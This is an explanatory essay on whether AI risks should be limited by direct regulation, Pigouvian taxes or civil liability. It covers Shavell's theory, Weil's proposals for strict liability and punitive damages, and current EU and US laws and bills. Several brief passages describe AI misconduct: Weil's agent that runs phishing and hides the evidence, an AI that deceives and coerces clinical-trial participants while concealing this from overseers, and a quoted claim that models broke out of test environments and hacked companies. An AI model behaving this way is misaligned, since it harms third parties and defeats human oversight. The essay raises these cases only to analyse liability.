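# Rules, taxes or liability: choosing how the law should limit AI risks

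## External harm and the three instruments

AI systems can harm people other than the developer (the company that builds an AI model) and its customers. This is external harm, which economists call a negative externality. The developer collects the revenue from a release while other people bear part of the harm, so a release can be profitable for the developer and still leave society worse off. Lawmakers have three main ways to correct this. They can write rules that the developer must follow (direct regulation), charge a tax that matches the harm (a Pigouvian tax), or let the people harmed sue for damages (civil liability). Economists compared the three for factories, oil tankers and cars well before anyone applied the comparison to AI, and much of that work is by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

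### Who bears the harm

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example of harm to outsiders. A user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent determines that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides the evidence well enough that a careful user would notice nothing. The victims never dealt with the developer or the user, so they cannot put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy or switching to a competitor, as customers usually do when a product is unsafe.

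That pressure depends on how much customers know about the risks. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, shows that firms have the right incentive to make products safe when customers can see each product's risk, because customers then pay less for a dangerous one. The incentive disappears if customers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse harm to users separately, as "internalities". They have in mind systems that exploit cognitive biases and lead people to choose against their own interests. A household can avoid that harm by not using the system, but it would still be exposed to external harm, which other people's use causes. In their model, external harm also grows in proportion to the number of users, so it depends on the scale of a release as well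 as the care taken.

Guerreiro and colleagues count fraud, false information, political polarisation and threats to financial stability among the external harms of AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) has a broader list that includes environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement of workers and artists, and systemic risks from rapid development of the most advanced models. The law can address some of these harms much more easily than others. A court can measure a fraud victim's loss, but political polarisation has no obvious plaintiff, and a worker displaced by AI generally has no claim to damages. A tax could in principle address polarisation or displacement if someone could put a figure on the harm.

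### When each instrument acts, and what the state must know

Direct regulation acts before harm occurs (ex ante), through rules that require, limit or forbid conduct whether or not it has caused harm. A legislature or an agency sets the standard, and money is involved mainly as a penalty for breaking it. Shavell often uses the example of a rule that factories install smoke arrestors. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to run certain safety tests before release. To write a good rule, the state has to know which precautions exist, what they cost and how much they reduce the harm.

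A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, equals the external harm that an activity causes or that the state expects it to cause. For a possible accident, the state multiplies the probability of the harm by its size and charges the developer that amount in advance, even if nothing goes wrong later. The state must estimate the expected harm, but it need not know the developer's costs or profits, because the developer weighs those against the tax.

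The tax has to vary with the precautions a company takes. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considers a tax that depends only on the amount of an activity, such as the quantity of oil a tanker company ships. The company will ship less oil, but it has no reason to train the crew better, hire a pilot boat or install sonar, since none of these lowers its tax.

Civil liability applies ex post, after harm has occurred. A court sets the amount, normally equal to the victim's loss. Under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence it pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. To apply strict liability, a court must establish who caused the harm and measure it.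 To apply negligence, it must also find out how much care the defendant took and decide how much it should have taken, which raises the same questions about cost and effectiveness that a regulator faces. Strict liability doesn't require the state to forecast the risk, but the developer still needs some idea of its own risk to respond sensibly to the threat of damages.

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Shavell's 2005 survey is mostly sceptical of them. An injurer who expects to pay more than the harm will take too many precautions, at least under strict liability, and may give up activities worth keeping. The main exception is for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If an injurer pays with probability q, damages of 1/q times the harm make the expected payment equal the harm, so a one-in-two chance of escape calls for double damages.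 On this reasoning, a firm should pay punitive damages for dumping toxic waste at night but not for causing the same harm in plain view.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains $300 million from releasing a system. If released untested, the system has a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of external harm, an expected harm of $500 million. Tests and fixes costing $100 million would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $100 million. On average, society loses $200 million from an untested release (300 minus 500) and gains $100 million from a tested one (300, minus 100 for the tests, minus 100 for the remaining harm). Without any law, however, the developer skips the tests, because it earns $300 million without them and only $200 million with them.

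The example counts the developer's gain as the whole benefit of release. If customers value the system at more than they pay for it, society's gain is larger.

Economists write the problem as choosing x to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. Here the total is $500 million without tests (nothing spent, plus 5% of $10 billion) and $200 million with them ($100 million spent, plus 1% of $10 billion). Each instrument gives the developer a different reason to prefer the lower total.

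A Pigouvian tax charges the developer $500 million for an untested release and $100 million for a tested one. The developer would lose $200 million if it skipped the tests and earn $100 million if it ran them, so it tests. Under strict liability, it pays nothing unless the accident happens, and then it owes the full $10 billion. Its expected payment for each option is the same as under the tax. A testing mandate removes the untested option, so the developer runs the tests and earns $200 million. Negligence works much like the mandate if the court regards the tests as reasonable care. A developer that skips them faces expected damages of $500 million, while one that runs them owes nothing even if the accident happens.

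The table gives the expected result of each choice, in millions of dollars, for this developer and for another that would gain only $150 million from the same system. Either developer can also choose not to release the system and earn nothing.

| | Gain of 300: untested | Gain of 300: tested | Gain of 150: untested | Gain of 150: tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | −200 | +100 | −350 | −50 |
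| Developer, no law | +300 | +200 | +150 | +50 |
| Developer, Pigouvian tax | −200 | +100 | −350 | −50 |
| Developer, strict liability | −200 | +100 | −350 | −50 |
| Developer, negligence | −200 | +200 | −350 | +50 |
| Developer, testing mandate | forbidden | +200 | forbidden | +50 |

All this assumes that everyone knows the odds, that the developer could pay $10 billion, that nobody evades the mandate or the tax, and that victims always sue and win. Guerreiro and colleagues drop the first assumption and let developers and regulators disagree about the odds. This leads them to prefer staged release, where a system goes first to a limited group and regulators decide whether to allow wider release based on what they observe.

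Even if the assumptions hold, the instruments differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk. Strict liability compensates the victims. A tax goes to the treasury, and victims get nothing unless the state chooses to pay them. Under a mandate, or under negligence when the developer has taken reasonable care, the victims bear the loss.

Under the mandate, the developer with only $150 million to gain will release its system even though society loses as a result. It runs the tests and keeps $50 million, while society loses $50 million, because the developer does not pay for the risk that remains after testing. A tax or strict liability would turn its $50 million profit into a $50 million loss, and it would stay out of the market. More generally, releasing this system benefits society only if the gain exceeds $200 million (the cost of the tests plus the remaining harm), but a developer under the mandate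 will release it whenever its gain exceeds $100 million. Any developer whose gain falls between those two figures will leave society worse off while complying with the law.

Shavell calls this the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care. Let b(z) be the benefit from doing something z times. The best outcome for society is for the activity to expand until the benefit of one more round, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)h, where x* is the best level of care and p(x*)h is the expected harm. Strict liability leads the injurer to that point. Under negligence, the injurer pays only for care, so it continues until b′(z) = x*. It therefore does too much, and the excess grows with the expected harm.

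Courts could in theory count the decision to act at all as part of reasonable care, but Weil points out that they rarely do. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether the company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

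A regulator could close the gap by forbidding the $150 million release, but it would need to know what the developer stood to gain, which the developer has reason to overstate. Shavell concludes in his survey that all the instruments reach the best outcome if the state has complete information about benefits, precautions and harm. A badly designed tax would deter a worthwhile release. If the state charged $500 million for any release, tested or not, the developer with $300 million to gain would abandon the system, and society would lose the $100 million that a tested release was worth.

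### Shavell's four considerations

Real firms and regulators do not satisfy the assumptions of the example, and the choice of instrument depends largely on which assumption is furthest from the truth. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

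Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because a firm tends to know its own activity better than an agency does. The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), considers firms that differ in how much harm they could do. The regulator knows the distribution but cannot tell the firms apart, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Its best choice is the standard that would suit a firm of average risk, which makes safer firms take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Suppose a third developer has the same odds and testing costs as in the example, but its worst accident would do $1 billion of harm instead of $10 billion. Testing would cost $100 million and lower expected harm from $50 million to $10 million. A uniform mandate would force this developer to waste $60 million, whereas under strict liability it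 would skip the tests. Regulation has the advantage where the agency knows something that firms do not. Firms that underestimate a hazard take too little care under liability, and a standard can correct this.

A firm's inability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. A firm that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm beyond the value of its assets. A rule that the state enforces before release works regardless of the firm's assets, although the state may have to back it with criminal penalties if fines would not deter the firm either.

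Liability is also weaker when injurers may escape suit. Harm may be hard to trace to its source, or spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile, and people exposed to an odourless carcinogen may not know it. In theory, punitive damages can make up for this. But if half of all injurers escape, the court in the example would have to award $20 billion for $10 billion of harm, and the limit on what the firm can pay would make that remedy less effective.

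Liability tends to cost less to administer, because courts and lawyers act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must also check firms that will never hurt anyone. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare. However, each case is expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Some rules also cost very little to enforce (an inspector can see whether a smokestack is high enough), and where pollution affects millions of people continuously, lawsuits would probably cost more than a rule or a tax.

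The four considerations do not produce a general ranking of the instruments. In the companion model, regulation is better than liability if firms' assets or the probability of suit are low enough, or if firms are similar enough that one standard fits nearly all of them. Otherwise, liability is better. Shavell thought the law of the time roughly followed this pattern, leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constraining activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

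## The case for rules set before release

Supporters of direct regulation argue that the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are hazardous enough to need it. Damages are a poor remedy for the harms they fear most, which include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and a system that escapes human control.

One reason for setting rules before release is that a developer may not have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the worked example has only $2 billion. Under strict liability it can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is $100 million if it releases without testing and $20 million if it tests first. Testing would cost $100 million and save it only $80 million, so it skips the tests and earns an expected $200 million, while society loses $200 million. A testing mandate avoids this problem.

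Even a rich developer may never face a claim if the harm is spread thinly. A $10 billion loss divided among 100 million people is only $100 each.

Other harm, such as a death, can't be undone, and a court can only order payment to the family. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is also irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the control of AI, including weak safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system.

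Competition strengthens the case for rules. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a rule that binds both removes this disadvantage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks. These policies are voluntary, and a company can weaken its own when a rival gets ahead.

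### Disclosure, testing, licences and bans

Direct regulation can take very different forms. One is a disclosure duty, which requires developers to publish how they assess and limit risk, and to report incidents. The regulator checks that the documents exist and that developers follow them. It can start work quickly because it doesn't have to know what a safe model looks like, but a developer with a poor plan can comply as long as it publishes and follows that plan.

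A testing mandate requires the developer to run certain evaluations or to let someone else run them. The regulator has to know which tests detect danger and needs staff and computing power to run them or check the results. Even then, a bad result may have no consequence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed federal framework under which a government agency would evaluate each model before release. The agency could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to keep up.

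Under licensing, the developer may not release a model until the regulator approves it. The developer has to make the case that the model is safe, and the regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator also becomes responsible for delay, since a useful model stays off the market while officials study it.

A ban requires the least judgment in each case because officials only have to detect the forbidden conduct, but lawmakers must be more confident beforehand than with any other kind of rule that no version of the conduct is worth allowing. Some bans still require officials to judge each case. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. To enforce it, someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as a licensing agency would.

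### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties now in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The developer runs the evaluation itself and needs no approval before release, although the European Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

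California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework has to address catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses which tests to run. The statute defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

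New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments for 2026. The amendments replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

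| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Main duties: revenue over $500 million | Main duties: revenue over $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
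| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties differ more than the duties. A company with a turnover of $10 billion can be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, and up to $1 million per violation in California. The Californian fine would do little to deter a developer that could save $100 million by skipping tests, though the bad publicity might. The Commission has been able to impose its fines only since August 2026. Its "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses but not the duties for models with systemic risk.

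Illinois passed a third state law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Many safety advocates think transparency is no longer enough. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards written by the government, with mandatory independent audits.

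### The American testing proposals

Members of Congress took up that demand in the autumn. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for federal law. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable safety standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

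Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that they planned to require independent testing of advanced systems after taking control in January. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the three, argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

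*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three substantial proposals that existed by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, and would require models to meet government standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model and have independent organisations do the verification. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have required a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to an outline from her office (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

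The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use this to ban fully automated AI research. Officials could issue emergency stop orders almost at once, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three bills is law.

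### What the regulator can know

A testing mandate does little good if the tests don't work. Suppose that in the worked example the mandated tests and fixes cut the chance of an accident from 5% to only 4.5%. The developer spends the $100 million, complies with the rule and earns $200 million. But the $100 million for the tests and the $450 million in remaining expected harm exceed the $300 million gain, so society loses $250 million. That is $50 million worse than an untested release, because the tests cost twice as much as the harm they prevent. Under strict liability or an accurate tax, a developer that knew the odds and could pay would have abandoned the system.

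Regulators could easily make this mistake, since an agency may see only the documents that the company gives it.

Supporters of rules reply that permission to release should depend on the test results. In the example, a tested release benefits society only if the remaining chance of an accident is below 2%, since a 2% chance of losing $10 billion cancels out the $200 million left after the tests. A licence with that ceiling would stop the release at 4.5% and allow it at 1%. The reply is sound, but it gives the regulator a harder job. The regulator must know what the release is worth to set the ceiling, and then distinguish a 1% risk from a 4.5% risk for a kind of accident that may never have happened.

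Rules set before release would also narrow the gap in knowledge between the government and AI companies by putting officials inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners with full access would check the safeguards during a model's development, as examiners do when they supervise large banks. This would take more skilled staff than disclosure laws do, but only a few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five such labs in the United States and suggests that direct government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

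A developer's estimate of risk is not always reliable. A regulator that collects incident reports from every company may notice a danger that each has dismissed as a rare fault.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

The ineffective tests in the example waste money, but they make the system slightly safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule could make a product less safe than no rule. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a deployer adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening.

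The state first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the system and pays for that work. Finally, the deployer can add more safety at its own expense or walk away. If it walks away, neither company earns anything.

In the simplest example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that raises safety by some amount pays the square of that amount. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

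Now the state requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then stop spending on safety, leaving the deployer to raise the level from zero to 0.49. This costs the deployer 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so its profit is only 0.0049, but that is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.245, more than its earlier profit, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

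Without the rule, the developer could not have gained this way. If it had done nothing, the deployer would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. With the rule, the developer can count on the deployer to do the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in which both companies get a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. There too, the minimum backfired when it was slightly too low and fell mainly on the deployer.

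The result depends on customers paying for safety, which gives the companies a reason to invest in it without a rule. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders and customers pay nothing to prevent it, the companies in the simple model spend nothing on safety without a rule, so a minimum cannot reduce their spending. The risk of backfiring is therefore greater where customers, reputation or the threat of lawsuits already lead companies to take some care.

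The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software firm can add checks to its own product but may be unable to fix a dangerous capability in the underlying AI model. If the deployer could not afford to reach the minimum alone, the developer would have to contribute or lose its revenue. The model assumes that companies obey the rule and that the developer cannot bind itself by contract to do its share. The result is theoretical and uses no data on real companies.

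Those who favour rules would regulate both companies and set the minimum at or above the unregulated level, where it cannot backfire in the model. In the example, if the state requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The rule commits both companies to extra effort they would have liked to promise. Without it, the promise would not have been credible, because the deployer moves last and would have gained by breaking it.

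The AI Act's systemic-risk duties, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all bind developers, so the paper's warning applies more to the common proposal to regulate only the uses of AI than to these laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that use-based regulation can still burden developers as heavily as rules on models, because the cost of compliance discourages customers from adopting AI.

### Rules that age

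A rule that suits today's models may not cover next year's. Ball points out that many early AI laws and bills based their thresholds on the computation used in training. Developers then found that further training in step-by-step reasoning could greatly improve an existing model, and the thresholds would have missed some of the resulting models, which were plainly at the frontier.

Efficiency gains cause the same problem more gradually. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, below both the Californian and European thresholds. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, small firms will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier, and they may be unable to afford compliance.

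Legislators have partly anticipated this. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model that falls below it as subject to the same rules. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Senator Cantwell's framework calls for regular updates to federal standards.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, covering everything a frontier developer builds, its research practices and its internal safeguards. A company changes less from year to year than its models do, and the revenue test in the two state laws is already a partial step toward this approach. Regulating the company would not keep tests from going out of date, however. An agency can revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is a reason to keep technical detail out of the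 statute. But doing so gives the agency more discretion, and companies will try to influence how the agency uses it.

### Who writes the rules

Large developers have the money and expertise to shape regulation in their favour, a problem known as regulatory capture. They might obtain weak rules, or rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. In June 2026 the company published its own plan for federal law, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*.

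Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. This is a critic's interpretation, and a company can have honest reasons for proposing a moderate bill. Laufer and colleagues offer another innocent explanation for such lobbying, which is that companies that depend on each other's safety work may all benefit from a rule that requires it of everyone.

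So far there is clearer evidence that industry has tried to influence the rules than that it has succeeded. The three bills before Congress in December are all stricter than the existing state laws. But the RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases after it passed and before it took effect, and industry groups had lobbied against the original version. Companies can also lobby over tax rates and limits on damages, so capture is a risk with taxes and liability too.

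Advocates of strong rules want the government, rather than the companies, to write the standards. The letter to the Senate asks for this and for auditors who are independent of the developers. It also asks Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws, so that a weak federal law would not become the limit everywhere. The state laws exempt firms with low revenue from their main duties, which protects small rivals from the cost, but a small firm could still build a dangerous model.

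Disclosure laws are the most vulnerable to this problem, because developers write the frameworks they must follow. In an August plan, ARI (2026) proposes to hold every published framework to federal minimum standards and have independent reviewers check compliance. The government would then need enough expertise of its own to decide what an adequate framework contains, or it would have to ask the developers.

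## The case for liability as the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance and tort law (the law that lets people sue whoever harmed them), would depend less on the government's expertise. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the core problem with frontier AI is external harm, and that liability addresses it directly while leaving the developer to work out how to reduce the risk.

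Developers usually know more than regulators about what their models can do and where the safeguards fail. Under strict liability, a developer that ignores this knowledge loses money. Suppose that in the worked example, after the usual tests, the engineers think of a new safeguard that would cost $30 million. It would cut the chance of the $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, which lowers expected harm by $50 million. The developer would adopt it under strict liability but would gain nothing by doing so under a testing mandate, and the regulator might not know that the safeguard was possible.

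The developer's expected liability also rises with the risk, without anyone having to revise a rule. If the next model has a 2% chance of causing the accident instead of 1%, the expected liability doubles from $100 million to $200 million.

An accurate tax would do the same, but Weil thinks taxes suit climate change better than AI. Economists can estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to measure beforehand how much one decision by a developer adds to the risk, but the harm is more likely to fall on identifiable people who can trace it to a particular system.

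### Why Weil wants strict liability

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law ignores the decision to build a system and expects too little of the company that builds it. If OpenAI ran all the standard tests before releasing a model and someone then bypassed its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, a court would probably not hold OpenAI liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were likely to fail.

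Standard practice is a low bar when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. In 2024 Anthropic suggested to California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil points out that the same letter described best practices in AI safety as a subject of original research. A developer could follow all of them and still release something dangerous. Under strict liability, it might wait until safety methods improve.

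American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. He expects judges to find strict liability easier to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

Courts may be unwilling to extend strict liability to frontier AI on their own. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that when judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Frontier AI might qualify, since few firms develop it and the risks could be unusually large. But courts rarely add to the list of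 abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable under this doctrine for dangerous objects the manufacturers have already sold.

A legislature could settle the matter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. The bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm. In its summary, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory.

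### Punitive damages for warning accidents

Strict liability works only if someone can collect the damages. A catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and cause more damage than any insurance policy covers, or disrupt society so badly that courts stop working. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. Since nobody could make the developer pay after the catastrophe, he would make it pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger, for having taken the risk.

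Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. He would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

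This award equals the expected harm of the catastrophe, but that is enough only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance of a revealing accident was one in four, Shavell's rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability would make the award four times as large.

Suppose that in the worked example the developer would pay nothing for the $10 billion catastrophe itself, but that smaller warning accidents occur with 25% probability if it releases the system untested and 5% if it tests first. Ordinary damages cover the harm from these accidents. With a further award of $2 billion per accident, the developer expects to pay an additional $500 million for an untested release and $100 million for a tested one, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe in each case. The developer therefore runs the tests, as it would under an accurate tax.

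The award is also one-fifth of the loss from the catastrophe, so a developer with only $2 billion in assets could pay it. That developer skipped the tests under ordinary strict liability.

The weakness is that a developer might prevent the warning accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. Suppose it can do this for $50 million, perhaps by training the system to avoid misconduct that people easily notice. The last column of the table shows the result.

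| | Release untested | Run the tests | Prevent only the warning accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Chance of a warning accident | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Expected punitive damages | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm from a catastrophe | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |
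| Developer's expected profit | −$200 million | +$100 million | +$150 million |
| Society's expected gain | −$200 million | +$100 million | −$250 million |

The developer now expects to pay $100 million, while society still faces an expected harm of $500 million. The developer earns more than it would by running the real tests, and society is worse off than with an untested release.

A court that understood what the developer had done could raise the award. In this example, warning accidents are normally five times as likely as catastrophes, but for this developer they are equally likely, so the right award would be the full $10 billion. Many developers could not pay that much, which was the original problem.

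Weil accepts that his proposal depends on warning accidents being much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, he calculates, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount a developer could insure. For a developer that can pay at most $2 billion, that limit is $2 trillion, but it falls to $20 billion with only ten warnings per catastrophe. He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but if warnings were rare he would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

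Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. A jury that put the chance at 10% instead of 5% would double the award. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and must make it before any system has failed. A jury can at least examine how a particular system went wrong. This is a fair answer to those who prefer licensing, but a jury may still learn little from a single small accident about how likely a much larger one was.

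American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Courts also dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and the award in the clinical-trial example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the necessary changes. A statute could remove the need to prove recklessness, but the limit on the size of awards is harder to change because the Supreme Court bases it on the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable.

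### Tort law as a gap-filler

Weil wrote his 2024 article as a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who give tort law a smaller role. They think tort law should fill the gap until the United States has meaningful regulation, and then support that regulation. If they had to choose between the two, they would choose regulation.

They agree that existing law already gives developers reason to be careful. A company may be liable for negligence if it asks its model to write a computer worm and lets the worm escape, if its model hacks into bank accounts when a user tells it to make money, or if it releases a model without safeguards and this helps a criminal. But courts have barely begun to decide such cases, and their rulings may differ between states. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse of their products, and they could treat AI developers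 similarly.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also see advantages in keeping tort law once regulation exists. Judges can consider each accident on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single regulator. The threat of damages gives a developer another reason to obey safety rules, since courts treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence.

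They doubt that tort law is enough on its own. They note that it is difficult to prove what caused a harm, that damages cannot deter harm larger than a company's assets, and that election interference produces no injury for which a court would normally award damages. Weil proposes punitive damages to address harm larger than a company's assets, but he concedes the point about election interference.

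Tort law may also develop too slowly. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements, which set no precedent. Weil agrees and therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance. Developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, so a clear statute could change their behaviour before anyone brings a case.

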